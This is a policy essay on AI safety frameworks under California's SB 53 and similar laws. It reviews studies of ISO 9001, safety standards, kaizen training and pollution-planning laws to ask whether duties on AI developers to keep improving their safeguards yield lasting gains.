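California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made such frameworks a legal duty. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations must publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them. The law doesn't specify the thresholds or the safeguards.

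A developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". It is allowed to weaken the framework, but within 30 days of any material change it must publish the new version and a justification.

When a duty comes from a developer's own framework, the developer can change what it requires. Suppose a framework forbids the release of any model that passes a certain test of biological skills until an outside team has failed to break its safeguards. A new model passes the test, and the outside team breaks the safeguards. If the developer releases the model anyway, it violates its framework and risks a fine. If it deletes the requirement before the release, it has apparently complied, provided that it publishes its reasons by the deadline, which may fall after the release. The EU's code of practice sets a shorter deadline, requiring signatories to send changes to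 the AI Office within five business days.

The obligation to give reasons still has some effect. A company would be embarrassed to write that it dropped a test because its model failed, and a false or misleading explanation could itself be a violation. The obligation works best against quiet changes, and would have done little to stop version 3 of Anthropic's RSP, which the company announced and defended at length. California also doesn't enforce Anthropic's RSP, because the company meets its legal obligations through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework.

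New York's RAISE Act takes the same approach. It was signed in December 2025, later amended to bring it closer to California's law, and applies from January 2027. Developers must review their frameworks every year and publish material changes, and they too may lower their own requirements. Illinois has since adopted a law that also builds on developers' frameworks.

These laws therefore require developers to reconsider their safety requirements, but do not stop them from lowering those requirements. That is defensible while the science is young, because a developer that could never lower a requirement would have good reason to promise very little, and could not drop a safeguard that turned out to be useless. But the laws rely on companies to choose the level of protection, and a yearly review does not ensure that the level rises with capabilities.

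### California's proposal for state-set standards

California's advisers now want to change that. In November 2026, the state published *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by its Government Operations Agency, which consulted four outside experts, including Gillian Hadfield and Alondra Nelson. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) summarises the recommendations.

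- The state, and not the companies, would set baseline safety standards for all AI developers.
- Independent bodies would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of incident and prepare verified procedures for shutting models down, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI models design their successors without human input.

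The first proposal addresses the main weakness of SB 53, because a developer could no longer lower the baseline by editing its own framework. The second would reduce the developer's influence over the tests. California could build on SB 813, an existing law that establishes a framework for independent verification organisations. The state would still have to write thresholds that remain meaningful for more than a few months, which Anthropic could not do even with full access to its own models. A state agency might do better by setting the level of risk and letting verifiers update the tests.

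Some developers might welcome such duties. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation requiring risk assessment, audits and speed limits on AI that improves AI. Parekh reports that Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted on its own. This fits the company's argument that it can accept stricter rules if its competitors must follow them too.

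The recommendations are not yet law, and federal action could limit them. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked for a proposal for a federal law that would override many of them. An executive order alone can't override SB 53, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling. When Governor Gavin Newsom presented the recommendations, he complained that the federal government had created no meaningful oversight of AI. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, developers' frameworks would again be mostly voluntary in the United States, and companies could weaken them without having to explain why.

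## What studies of ISO 9001 show about required improvement

Most duties on AI developers are too new for anyone to have measured their effects, but researchers have compared companies certified to ISO 9001 with uncertified ones many times. Almost 900,000 companies held a certificate by the end of 2006, and since the 2000 edition the standard has required companies to keep improving their quality management systems. The better studies suggest that certification does some good, but they give little reason to credit the improvement requirement.

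### Why certified companies may do better anyway

Suppose a region has 100 factories. Forty are well run and make 2 defective parts per 1,000, and sixty are badly run and make 6. Getting certified is easier for a factory that already keeps good records, so 30 of the well-run factories do it and only 10 of the badly run ones. Suppose also that certification has no effect on defects. The certified factories still average 3 defective parts per 1,000 and the others 5.3, so someone who simply compared the two groups would conclude that certification cut defects by more than 40 percent.

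Researchers call this a selection effect. Corbett, Montes-Sancho and Kirsch (2005), in *The Financial Impact of ISO 9000 Certification in the United States*, cite an example from the Basque Country. Heras, Dick and Casadesús found there that more profitable companies were more likely to seek ISO 9000 certification, but did not become more profitable as a result. (ISO 9000 is the family of standards to which ISO 9001 belongs.)

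Selection can also hide a benefit. If a company seeks a certificate because its customers have started to complain, it will look worse than its uncertified competitors even if the work of getting certified helps.

The usual remedy is to pair each certified company with a similar uncertified one and compare how the two change. If a certified factory goes from 5 defects to 3 while its match goes from 5 to 4, the estimated effect is a reduction of 1 defect, not 2. This removes differences that existed from the start, but not the effects of other changes that happen at the same time. For example, a new manager might apply for certification and replace worn-out machines in the same year, and the researchers would then attribute the improvement from the new machines to certification.

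### Profits after certification

Corbett and colleagues linked a register of American ISO 9000 certificates to the accounts of listed manufacturers from 1987 to 1997. Of 7,238 manufacturers, 1,103 had obtained at least one certificate. The researchers could match 554 of these with uncertified companies in the same industry of similar size and return on assets (operating income as a share of assets). They matched the companies using data from two years before certification, because preparing for it takes 6 to 18 months and any benefit could begin during that time.

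By the third year after certification, return on assets had risen 3.9 percentage points more at the certified companies than at their matches. The certified companies had started from an average of 15.7 percent, so this is a relative gain of about a quarter. Their production costs, as a share of sales, fell 3.3 points more than those of the matched companies. Less scrap and rework would explain that, but Corbett and colleagues had no figures on defects.

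The size of the effect depends heavily on the choice of matches. Corbett and colleagues tried six ways of choosing them, and the average gain in the third year ranged from 2.3 to 9.0 points. The gain was statistically significant with all six, though only 147 of the 554 companies had usable data for that year.

Corbett and colleagues also checked whether the certified companies were already pulling ahead before they decided to seek a certificate, and whether the companies they were matched with had one unusually good year and then fell back to normal. They found traces of both, but too small to account for the result. They still think something besides certification probably contributed, because the effect is so large.

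Many of the certified companies stayed about as profitable as before, while the uncertified companies matched with them became less profitable. Corbett and colleagues conclude that certification helps a company maintain its profitability more than increase it. They also report a suggestion that some companies have a "gene for good management" that stays inactive until something outside the company switches it on. Preparing for certification could be such a trigger, but it would do little for a company without the gene. If that is right, making certification compulsory by law would achieve less per company than the voluntary scheme did, because it would also reach companies that lack the gene.

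Every certificate in the study was issued before the 2000 edition of ISO 9001, so none of these companies had a duty to improve continually. The strongest financial evidence for ISO 9001 therefore supports something much closer to a duty to maintain effectiveness.

### Jobs, pay and injuries

Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, used a matched sample of nearly 1,000 California companies to study how adopting ISO 9001 affects employees. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business than matched non-adopters. Among the survivors, sales, employment, payroll and average pay grew faster at the adopters. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

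The survival result is the hardest to interpret. Managers who expect their company to close next year won't pay for a certificate, and researchers can infer only part of what managers expect from past accounts. Faster sales growth could also come from customers who buy only from certified suppliers, whether or not the products got better.

ISO 9001 is not a safety standard, so even a slight fall in injuries is a welcome side effect. The cost figures are less clear because, in Levine and Toffel's test of their matching, adopters' injury costs appear to have been rising relative to those of the other companies before certification. Flat costs afterwards could mean that certification stopped the rise or that the rise ended by itself.

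### Injuries under a safety standard

OHSAS 18001 was a workplace health and safety management standard and the basis of today's ISO 45001. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel, 2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with US Bureau of Labor Statistics injury data for individual workplaces.

They first found a selection effect, in which workplaces with fewer injuries were more likely to adopt the standard. According to Bureau Veritas, a company that sells certification, an earlier version of the study found that each additional injury or illness was associated with 21 percent lower odds of adoption, and each case serious enough to keep someone off work with 36 percent lower odds. A customer who sees the certificate can therefore expect a safer workplace than average, even if certification itself does nothing to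 improve safety.

Viswanathan and colleagues calculated how likely each workplace was to seek certification, then compared changes over time in certified workplaces with changes in uncertified ones that had been about equally likely to seek it. They estimated that certification reduced the total number of injury and illness cases by 20 percent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24 percent.

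A safety regulator should give this result more weight than the ones on profits, because it measures harm to people. But the study had roughly 300 certified workplaces and no random assignment, so BSI, which also sells certification, overstates the result by calling it conclusive proof. Employers also record the injuries themselves. Certified employers might count them more carefully, which would hide part of the benefit, or feel more pressure to keep their figures low, which would exaggerate it.

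Spanish data are less encouraging. Across 5,147 firms, certification to OHSAS 18001 was only weakly associated with lower accident rates, and it was more common in sectors with worse accident records. So the selection effect that makes certification a good sign in the United States can be reversed in another country.

OHSAS 18001 required every certified workplace to improve continually, but also to identify hazards, train staff and investigate accidents, so the 20 percent is an estimate for all the duties together. *The Future in Focus*, an interview about the study that was published by LRQA, another certifier, notes that certification does not in itself require any particular level of safety performance.

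### Did the improvement duty add anything?

In an ideal study, half of a few hundred similar factories would have a duty to maintain their management systems, the other half would have a duty to improve them, and researchers would count defects for ten years. Nobody has reason to pay for this. The closest substitute is the 2000 revision of ISO 9001, because companies with the old certificate and companies with the new one operated side by side for about three years.

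Martínez-Costa and colleagues (2009), in *ISO 9000/1994, ISO 9001/2000 and TQM*, used that overlap. In March 2003 they sent a questionnaire to the quality managers of nearly 3,000 Spanish manufacturers with more than 100 employees, and 713 replied. After dropping incomplete answers, the researchers compared 249 companies certified under the 1994 edition, 224 certified under the 2000 edition and 104 with no certificate. The managers rated their companies against their main competitors on nine measures, from "much worse" to "much better".

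The table shows how far the companies under the 2000 edition were ahead of those under the 1994 edition. The unit is Cohen's d, the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Measure | Lead of the 2000 edition | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Customer satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.12 to 0.48 |
| Design quality | 0.26 | 0.08 to 0.44 |
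| Unit production costs | 0.22 | 0.04 to 0.40 |
| Market share | 0.13 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Manufacturing quality | 0.13 | −0.05 to 0.31 |
| Employee satisfaction | 0.02 | −0.16 to 0.20 |
| Cycle time | −0.01 | −0.19 to 0.17 |
| Fast delivery | −0.08 | −0.26 to 0.10 |
| Flexibility | −0.09 | −0.28 to 0.09 |

Even the largest of these differences is modest. With a d of 0.3, a randomly chosen company under the newer edition would score higher than a randomly chosen company from the other group about 58 times in 100. Manufacturing quality, the measure closest to a count of defects, shows no clear difference. Companies under the 2000 edition rated themselves better on design quality and worse on fast delivery than companies without a certificate did, with no clear difference on the other seven measures.

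Martínez-Costa and colleagues also asked about total quality management (TQM), a broad approach to quality that includes continuous improvement. Companies using the newer edition scored somewhat higher on product design, leadership, process management and relations with suppliers, with values of d between 0.21 and 0.32. They had no clear lead on managing the workforce, which covered teamwork and solving problems in small groups. This last result gives little support to the hope that a duty to improve will produce something like kaizen.

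It is unclear how much of this the improvement duty explains, because the 2000 edition also changed several other things. For example, it required companies to monitor what their customers thought of them, which may well be why customer satisfaction shows the largest gap. Old certificates remained valid until the end of 2003, so the companies that switched early were probably the keener ones, which would make the new edition look better than it was. The managers were also judging their own companies, and those who had just converted to the new standard had some reason to think it was worth the trouble. On the other hand, the edition was little more than two years old when the questionnaire went out, which is a short time for a duty of steady improvement to show results.

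Martínez-Costa and colleagues conclude that companies under the new edition did not perform noticeably better. The figures make a large benefit unlikely, at least in the first two years and as far as quality managers can tell. A small benefit remains possible, and a few measures suggest one.

Comparing ISO 9001 with ISO 13485 would better isolate the effect of required improvement, since the two standards are otherwise similar. None of the studies discussed here makes that comparison, and it would be hard to do well because device makers also answer to inspectors who can order changes or block sales. A researcher would probably need two groups of device makers in the same market, one certified to both standards and the other only to ISO 13485.

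### Gains that stop after certification

Gotzamani, Theodorakioglou and Tsiotras (2006), in *A longitudinal study of the ISO 9000 (1994) series' contribution towards TQM*, followed certified companies in Greece over time. They found that the standard helps a company make an initial improvement in quality but "cannot guarantee that this improvement continues after certification". They call certification a first step that should not be the last.

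The American figures fit this. In their main comparison, Corbett and colleagues found that companies pulled ahead around the time of certification and kept the lead for at least three years, but made no further abnormal gains after certification. This makes sense because people preparing a factory for its first audit write down every process, often for the first time, and discover steps that no longer serve any purpose. By the third annual audit, there are far fewer such steps left to find.

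Both studies concern editions of the standard that did not require companies to improve, and such a requirement should prevent a plateau after certification. Gotzamani and colleagues suggested that researchers study whether the 2000 edition could restart improvement. The Spanish survey gives little reason to expect that it could, but it came too early to settle the question. Settling it would require following the same companies for five or ten years under the newer edition.

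A safety regulator should worry less about another kind of fading, the loss of competitive advantage as more companies adopt the standard. Benner and Veloso, whose 2008 study Martínez-Costa and colleagues summarise, proposed that early adopters of ISO 9000 gain a financial advantage that late adopters don't, because by the time the late adopters join, everyone has made the same generic improvements. Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's magazine, makes a similar point about process management in general. But if every factory in an industry halves its defects, customers get better parts even though no factory gains on the others. Studies that compare companies with their competitors will miss that benefit. The Spanish survey has this weakness, because managers reported only their position relative to competitors and more than four-fifths of the companies analysed were certified.

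### Certificates without the practice

Decoupling means having the certificate or the paperwork without the practice it describes. Corbett and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that some companies take the standard's principles seriously while others do the minimum needed to pass the audit. They also cite a 2001 American review that found noticeable differences in how auditors interpreted ISO 14001, the environmental counterpart of ISO 9001. Because of such differences, a company that wants to get certified with little effort can look for a lenient auditor.

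A duty to improve is especially easy to meet on paper. A list of projects like the one Munro saw may be enough, and a quality manager can compile it in the weeks before an audit, even if the duty prompted none of the projects. A duty to keep late deliveries below 5 percent is harder to meet only on paper, because each delivery was either late or on time.

Decoupling may also help explain why the studies' results differ so much. Martínez-Costa and Martínez-Lorente (2007), in *A triple analysis of ISO 9000 effects on company performance*, used objective measures instead of managers' opinions and found that ISO 9000 can reduce profitability, the opposite of the American result. They note that the standard has become almost compulsory in some markets and warn that a company gains no competitive advantage if it adopts the standard only to comply. Such a company pays for auditors and paperwork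 but changes little else. If a sample contains many such companies, the average effect will be small or negative, even when the standard helps those that take it seriously.

Two studies by Naveh and Marcus support the more hopeful half of that explanation. Their 2005 study, as Martínez-Costa and colleagues summarise it, found that operating performance improved more in companies that made better use of the standard in daily practice and as a catalyst for change. Their earlier survey of American companies, cited by Corbett and colleagues, found that going beyond the requirements made the standard more valuable to a company.

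The selection problem also arises among certified companies. Those that use the standard every day may be the ones that would have improved without it, so their gains are weak grounds for making daily use a duty. Naveh and Marcus, like Corbett and colleagues, also appear to have collected their data under the older edition, which did not require companies to keep improving. The companies that gained most went further than that edition required. This shows that continual improvement can benefit a company, but it is little evidence of whether a duty can bring it about in a company that isn't interested.

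### When routine improvement crowds out new work

Fading and decoupling can make a duty achieve too little, but problems could also arise when a company takes improvement seriously. In *Process Management and Technological Innovation*, Benner and Tushman (2002) followed patents and ISO 9000 certificates in the paint and photography industries over 20 years. They used the certificates as a sign of how far each firm had adopted process management, which involves mapping, standardising and refining routines. In both industries, firms with more process management produced more inventions that built on their existing knowledge, and these inventions made up a larger share of their patents.

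Benner and Tushman give two reasons for this. Standard routines reduce variation, which is often how unusual ideas start, and process management affects which ideas get funded. Suppose the team that runs an AI developer's request filter has two proposals. One is to retrain the filter on recent attacks, which should raise the blocking rate by two points before the next audit. The other is to build a monitor that reads the model's internal activity while it writes an answer, which would take a year and might not work. A manager who has to show measurable improvement every year will usually choose the first, which is the better choice for that year.

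The finding is an association, and an ageing industry may lead a firm both to seek certificates and to stick to what it knows. A larger share of incremental patents also doesn't prove that a firm did less new work, since it may have done as much as before and added many small inventions.

Benner's later study, *Dynamic or static capabilities?*, is more telling because it follows the photography industry through a real technological break, a decade in which digital technology replaced film. Companies were adopting ISO 9000 practices during the same years, so Benner could compare how quickly they released digital products. More process management was associated with a weaker response to the new technology. A film manufacturer could have recorded improvements in its coating process every month while its product was becoming obsolete.

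*Exploitation, exploration, and process management* (Benner and Tushman, 2003), a theoretical paper, generalises from such cases. It argues that process management benefits organisations in stable conditions but is "fundamentally inconsistent with all but incremental innovation and change". The evidence from two industries supports a weaker claim, that process management makes large changes less likely unless somebody protects them.

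This objection also applies to a duty to maintain effectiveness, which could have the same result. Most of the certificates in the paint and photography study were issued under editions of the standard that did not require improvement, so the likely cause is the general practice of managing by documented routine. A duty to improve may make the problem worse, because it adds a yearly demand for progress that an auditor can see, and small changes to existing routines are the most reliable way to meet that demand.

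### What carries over to AI developers

These are studies of factories and other established workplaces, and most of the certificates are more than ten years old. Still, a good part of a frontier developer's safety work is similar. Staff have to review flagged conversations on time, keep complete logs, install security updates, and check that a filter is switched on in every product that needs it. Failures at these tasks are frequent and easy to count, like late deliveries or minor injuries. For this kind of work, the American evidence gives some reason to expect a moderate benefit from a certified management system, most of it around the time the developer first sets the system up.

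The selection effect should also apply to ISO/IEC 42001. A developer that volunteers for certification today is probably more careful than average, so its certificate gives customers some evidence of that care. It would no longer do so if a law required every developer to have one. The law would also bring in companies that want only the certificate, and average results from volunteers would poorly predict what those companies will do.

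The results apply much less well to the most serious risks. Viswanathan and colleagues could measure a 20 percent reduction because injuries happen often and American law requires employers to record them. AI developers have no such record. People who have to show improvement will work on what they can count. A chemical plant can halve the number of sprained ankles without making an explosion less likely, and a developer can likewise halve the number of late alerts without making serious misuse less likely.

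The studies described here also don't involve an opponent. An attacker, unlike a defect in a metal part, can study the inspection process and look for a way around it, so these studies can't show whether a required improvement would keep working after an attacker responds to it.

The American manufacturers took up to 18 months to prepare for certification, and Corbett and colleagues followed the results for three years after that. A frontier developer would release several generations of models in that time, and a routine its staff perfected for one generation may be of little use for the next. Photography is therefore a closer parallel than most of the other industries. Its established companies had about a decade to respond to digital technology, and process management still seems to have slowed them down.

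Unlike film manufacturers, AI developers have exploratory research as their main business, so they are unlikely to run out of new ideas in general. The more plausible danger is that safety work becomes routine, with targets and audits, while the people who build more capable models are free to experiment. A developer could guard against this by applying the duty to improve to its daily safety operations and giving research on new kinds of safeguard a separate budget, without judging that research by this year's blocking rate. ISO/IEC 42001 would allow that arrangement but doesn't require it, and an auditor who found that the filter had improved by two points would have no reason to ask why the monitor was never built.

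## What studies of kaizen and improvement programmes show about lasting gains

It is hard to tell from studies of ISO 9001 whether certification improves companies or well-run companies seek certification. Economists have avoided this problem by giving management training to randomly chosen factories, and in some cases they returned years later. None of these experiments involved a legal duty to improve, so they show how long improvements last without enforcement.

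### Weaving mills near Mumbai

In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) report an experiment that began in 2008 with 17 large cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month examining plants and recommending changes. In the treatment plants, they stayed four more months to help managers adopt up to 38 standard practices, such as servicing looms before they break down and recording defects by type. Before the experiment, 93 percent of the treatment plants recorded defects, but only 29 percent monitored them daily and none had a standard way of acting on the figures.

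Productivity at plants in the treatment group rose by 17 percent in the first year, and the researchers estimated that annual profits rose by about $325,000 per plant. Defects fell by about half, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation.

The consultants returned in 2017, and Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, report what they found.

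| Share of the 38 practices in use | 2008 | 2011 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plants with five months of consulting | 25% | 60% | 46% |
| Plants with one month of consulting | 28% | 40% | 32% |

The treatment plants had lost 40 percent of their gain, and the other plants about two-thirds of theirs. In these simple averages, the treatment plants' lead narrowed from 20 to 14 percentage points. The main estimate, which adjusts for each plant's starting score, puts the lead at about 20 points in both years. By either measure, much of the benefit lasted longer than the three years consultants traditionally expect.

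Every treatment plant scored higher in 2011 than in 2008, but lower in 2017 than in 2011. The plants did not keep improving on their own, although kaizen's advocates expect that of a company that learns to measure and correct its work.

Performance held up better than the practices did. By 2017, treatment firms ran about 50 percent more looms per employee than they would have without the consulting. The researchers had no budget to collect output figures again, so they infer from the loom numbers that each worker produced about 35 percent more. The estimate is imprecise because it is based on 17 firms.

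The treatment plants dropped 16.7 percent of practices after 2011. The biggest reason was a change of plant manager, which accounted for 9.9 of those points. Another common reason was that directors were busy, often with other parts of the business. In some cases, managers decided that a practice wasn't worth the trouble.

Plants never dropped 14 of the 38 practices once they had adopted them. These included preventive maintenance and recording defects by type, both closely tied to the first visible gains. Plants most often gave up displaying written procedures on walls, along with practices that took managers' time every day, such as meetings about defects.

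Some of this decay was therefore sensible. A fixed duty to maintain all 38 practices would have made plants keep up wall charts that nobody used, whereas a duty to keep the system effective would have let plants drop them. The daily defect meeting is harder to judge, because it can seem useless for months and then reveal a serious problem. A manager who judges it by last month's results will be tempted to cancel it.

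### Kaizen training in Vietnam

The Indian consulting was too expensive to offer to thousands of small firms. *Sustained Impacts of Kaizen Training* (Higuchi, Nam and Sonobe, 2015) reports a trial of much cheaper training in two industrial villages near Hanoi, one making steel products and the other knitwear. In 2010, the researchers randomly invited some of 312 small manufacturers to a classroom course, visits from instructors, or both, and left the rest as a control group. The course took 2.5 hours a day for 15 days and covered kaizen, marketing and bookkeeping. The visits took two or three days, and instructors showed owners how to organise the workshop and involve their workers.

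Only 38 percent of invited steel firms and 58 percent of invited knitwear firms attended at least ten days of the course, although none refused the visits. Two years later, the training had led participating knitwear firms to use about 3.5 more of the 11 kaizen practices on the researchers' list, and steel firms about 2 more.

The knitwear firms also seem to have earned more. Their value added (sales minus materials and most other costs except labour) was roughly double what it would have been without training, though the estimate is only marginally significant. Untrained knitwear firms had 7 percent of their 2012 output unsold at the end of the year, while firms that had received visits had almost none. The steel firms showed no clear financial gain. Kaizen instructors like to rearrange a workshop by trial and error, which is easy with knitting machines and very hard with heavy steel equipment.

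The researchers kept returning until 2021. Higuchi, Nam and Sonobe (2023), in *Do Management Interventions Last?*, found that trained firms stayed ahead of untrained firms for at least five years but had no lead after ten. Their figures for the two villages together suggest something other than decay. The table shows how many more or fewer kaizen practices firms used than the untrained firms did in April 2011, adjusted for their scores before the training.

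| Survey | Untrained firms | Trained firms | Lead of trained firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2011 | 0 | +1.7 | 1.7 |
| January 2013 | −0.2 | +1.9 | 2.1 |
| Early 2016 | −2.6 | +0.8 | 3.4 |
| Early 2017 | −2.1 | +0.9 | 3.0 |
| April 2021 | +2.0 | +1.6 | −0.4 (not significant) |

In 2021, the trained firms used about as many practices as they had just after the training, but their lead had disappeared because the untrained firms had caught up. The lead was largest in 2016, when use of the practices had fallen in both groups, and fallen further among the untrained firms. A regulator who looked only at the lead would have thought the programme was most successful after this decline.

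These scores cover only firms that were still operating, which by 2021 meant 172 of the original 312. Badly managed firms were more likely to close, so some of the catching up may have happened because the weakest untrained firms had closed. The financial results also fluctuated, with trained firms having clearly higher value added in 2010 and 2016 but not in 2012, 2015, 2019 or 2020.

### Kaizen training in East Africa

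In Tanzania, the financial benefit of kaizen training took years to appear. In *Short and Longer Run Impacts of Kaizen Management Training*, Higuchi and Sonobe (2016) studied 109 small garment makers in Dar es Salaam, most of them run by women. They randomly offered owners a four-week classroom course, two to eight visits from instructors, both or neither. They then checked 27 practices, from keeping sales records to having a set place for every tool.

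The training had added 3.4 practices soon after the classroom course, and it still added 2.6 three years after the programme. In between, owners tried many practices and kept those that suited their business. Untrained owners did the same, because they heard about kaizen from their neighbours. Their average score rose from 10 to 17 within a year and a half of the training, then fell to 13.

The training had no clear effect on value added in the first two years of data. By 2013, owners who had received both kinds of training earned about $9,600 a year more than they otherwise would have, roughly two-thirds of the average firm's value added before the programme. Those who had received only one kind had no clear gain. The result is encouraging but fragile, because only 26 firms were offered both kinds and the effect is no longer statistically significant when the researchers analyse proportional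 changes, which give less weight to a few large firms.

The delay matters when evaluating a new duty, because an inspector who reviewed the Tanzanian programme after a year would have seen many new practices but no financial benefit, and might have cancelled it.

Evidence from Kenya is weaker. Mano, Akoten and colleagues (2013), in *Teaching KAIZEN to Small Business Owners*, planned a randomised experiment with metalworkers in Nairobi, but violence after the 2007 election forced them to invite everyone. Of 85 owners, 34 took a 13-day course. Between 2007 and the six months after the course, participants' average monthly gross profit rose by 73 percent, while the other owners' profit fell by 16 percent. But the participants had chosen to join, and the estimated benefit shrank considerably when the researchers compared owners with similar earlier sales. The follow-up was also too short to show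 whether any gains lasted.

### Do short kaizen events last?

Many companies practise kaizen through events in which a team spends a few days improving one process, then returns to its normal work. Glover, Farris and colleagues (2011) studied 65 such events at eight manufacturers, but they tracked employees' attitudes and commitment. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether processes that became faster were still faster a year later.

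The Vietnamese firms that received only the instructors' visits provide rough, indirect evidence about kaizen events, because the visits gave them two or three days of similar practical help. The 16 knitwear firms in this group used 3.5 more practices than untrained firms soon after the visits, and 4.2 more two years later. The ten steel firms used about 0.9 more both times. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that the effects of a brief intervention can last at least two years if it suits the process.

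These workshops also had an advantage over larger companies because the owner usually ran the workshop herself. The person who had learned the method was therefore still there two years later, whereas in the Indian mills that person was often an employee who could leave.

### The capability trap

Managers can drop a useful practice even if they believe in it. *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes how this happens through a capability trap, in which people meet current targets by taking time from maintenance and learning, which makes later targets harder to meet.

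Suppose an AI developer has ten reviewers who check alerts about suspicious conversations. Together they work 400 hours a week.

1. At first, the team receives 1,400 alerts a week. Each takes 15 minutes, so the alerts take 350 hours, and the team spends the other 50 correcting the rules that cause false alarms.
2. The company releases a new model, and alerts rise to 1,600 a week. They now take all 400 hours, so the team stops correcting the rules.
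3. For a few weeks, the reviewers check every alert on time. Their manager concludes that the team had some slack.
4. Users' behaviour changes, nobody updates the rules, and alerts grow by 3 percent a month.
5. After three months, the team receives about 1,750 alerts, which take 437 hours. The reviewers start to rush, the manager demands more effort, and nobody has time to correct the rules.

The last step reinforces the second, so the problem grows without any further outside pressure. If the team tries to break the cycle by setting aside 50 hours for the rules again, its weekly shortfall will rise from 37 hours to 87 until the corrections reduce the number of alerts. A manager with a weekly target will therefore see results get worse before they improve.

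Repenning and Sterman explain the trap by distinguishing defects from the problems that cause them. Repairing a defective part removes one defect, while replacing the dull tool that made it prevents all the defects the tool would have caused. People still tend to choose the repair because the defective part is visible, the benefit is certain and immediate, and the company has already spent money on the part.

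Managers can also misread why output falls. If they think the staff are lazy, they push them harder. Output then rises for a while because the staff skip maintenance, which seems to prove the managers right. When output falls again, they take this as more evidence of laziness and add more controls.

Repenning and Sterman based this account on two programmes at a division of an American carmaker, both led by the same executive. Between 1988 and 1995, the first programme cut the time needed to make a product from about 15 days to less than one. Plants measured how much of that time added anything to the product, which was often less than 1 percent. At the pilot plant, production time fell by more than half in the first year, so people could quickly see that the effort was working.

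The second programme was supposed to speed up product development. Engineers had to learn new design software, document their work and store proven designs in a shared library, on top of their usual tasks. To meet the launch date, engineers on the pilot projects abandoned much of the method. One recalled, "The only thing they shoot you for around here is missing product launch." Senior managers blamed a lack of discipline, although the engineers mostly agreed that the method was good.

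Two programmes at one company can't show how common the trap is, and the researchers built their theory to explain these cases. Still, the theory fits the Indian mills, where practices that needed managers' daily attention were among the first to go. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), an earlier article by the same researchers, suggests in its title why the trap is a particular danger for safety work. A carmaker eventually notices unsold or defective cars, but a developer that stops testing for a rare kind of misuse may notice nothing for years, and would have trouble proving that the tests had prevented anything.

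### When a successful programme undermines itself

*Unanticipated Side Effects of Successful Quality Programs* (Sterman, Repenning and Kofman, 1997) describes how the American chipmaker Analog Devices avoided the trap at first but still got into financial trouble. The company began a large quality programme in 1987. Within a few years, it had doubled the share of usable chips it produced, halved its production time and cut product defects by a factor of ten. But its financial results got worse, and it laid off workers in 1990.

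The three researchers used interviews, company records and a computer simulation to explain why. Manufacturing improved much faster than product development, which is more complex and takes longer to change. The factories could soon make far more chips, but the company didn't have enough new products to use the extra capacity. It also lowered its prices because production costs had fallen, but its spending on research and administration didn't fall proportionately. With idle capacity and thinner margins, it cut jobs. Some of the employees who had been asked to find more efficient ways of working now had reason to fear that the next improvement would eliminate their own jobs, and support for the programme weakened.

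A weak market also hurt the company in those years, and a simulation can only estimate how much the programme contributed. But the mechanism doesn't depend on the exact share. If the ten reviewers find a way to check alerts in half the time and their employer then lays off five of them, the other five will probably keep their next idea to themselves. The employer would also lose the time it needed to look for new kinds of attack.

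An improvement programme can also cause harm by moving the bottleneck. Suppose a developer automates its safety tests and cuts the time they take from two weeks to two days. The company may then release models more often, leaving the people who interpret the results and build safeguards less time for each one. If they work no faster than before, each release may be no safer even though the tests have improved.

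### When the law required companies to plan improvements

These programmes were all voluntary. The nearest evidence on a legal duty comes from American pollution law. From the late 1980s, 14 states required factories that used toxic chemicals to study their production processes and write plans for reducing pollution. The laws generally let factories set their own goals and didn't require them to carry out their plans. They closely resemble the safety management duties AI developers now face, which also leave many choices to the company.

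Bennear (2007), in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?*, compared factories in these states with factories elsewhere, using records for about 31,000 factories. Those that had to plan cut their toxic releases by about 30 percent more than the others did. The effect was clear for about six years after the requirement began, but she could not detect one after that.

The effect is surprisingly large for a law that required only a plan. Managers probably found savings they had never looked for, such as a solvent they could reuse or a cheaper substitute for it. This would also explain why the effect ended, since managers can discover the same waste only once. The effect may instead have ended because they began to copy the previous plan and change the date. The two explanations call for different remedies, because an inspector can act against copied plans but can't create easy savings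 where none are left.

Pollution didn't necessarily return when the effect was no longer detectable. As in Vietnam, the other factories may have caught up, or the regulated ones may have kept their earlier gains and stopped adding to them. The states that chose to pass these laws may also have differed from the others in ways that affected pollution. The factories reported their own releases, although those in states without planning laws had to do the same.

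An AI developer that has never examined its safety process systematically will probably find worthwhile improvements when the law requires it to look. But if the duty is left unchanged, lawmakers can't assume that the tenth yearly plan will achieve as much as the first. A new model can bring new risks that are as easy to overlook as the solvent once was. That might keep planning useful for longer, but only if the developer examines the new model afresh instead of updating last year's document.

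### Which conditions for lasting gains does an AI developer have?

Gains lasted best where managers had time for them, people could see the results, the staff who understood the practice stayed, and the process didn't change too much. The evidence for each condition is uneven, and the mills and workshops studied often lacked practices that are standard at large technology companies. A frontier developer meets some of these conditions better than the mills and workshops did, and others worse.

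Developers can afford more managers, but product launches, customers and competitors also take up their senior people's time. The carmaker's engineers faced a similar problem. Anthropic's late and rushed tests in 2024 look like an early sign of the same pressure. A company can protect time for maintenance by reserving hours that managers may not reassign before a launch.

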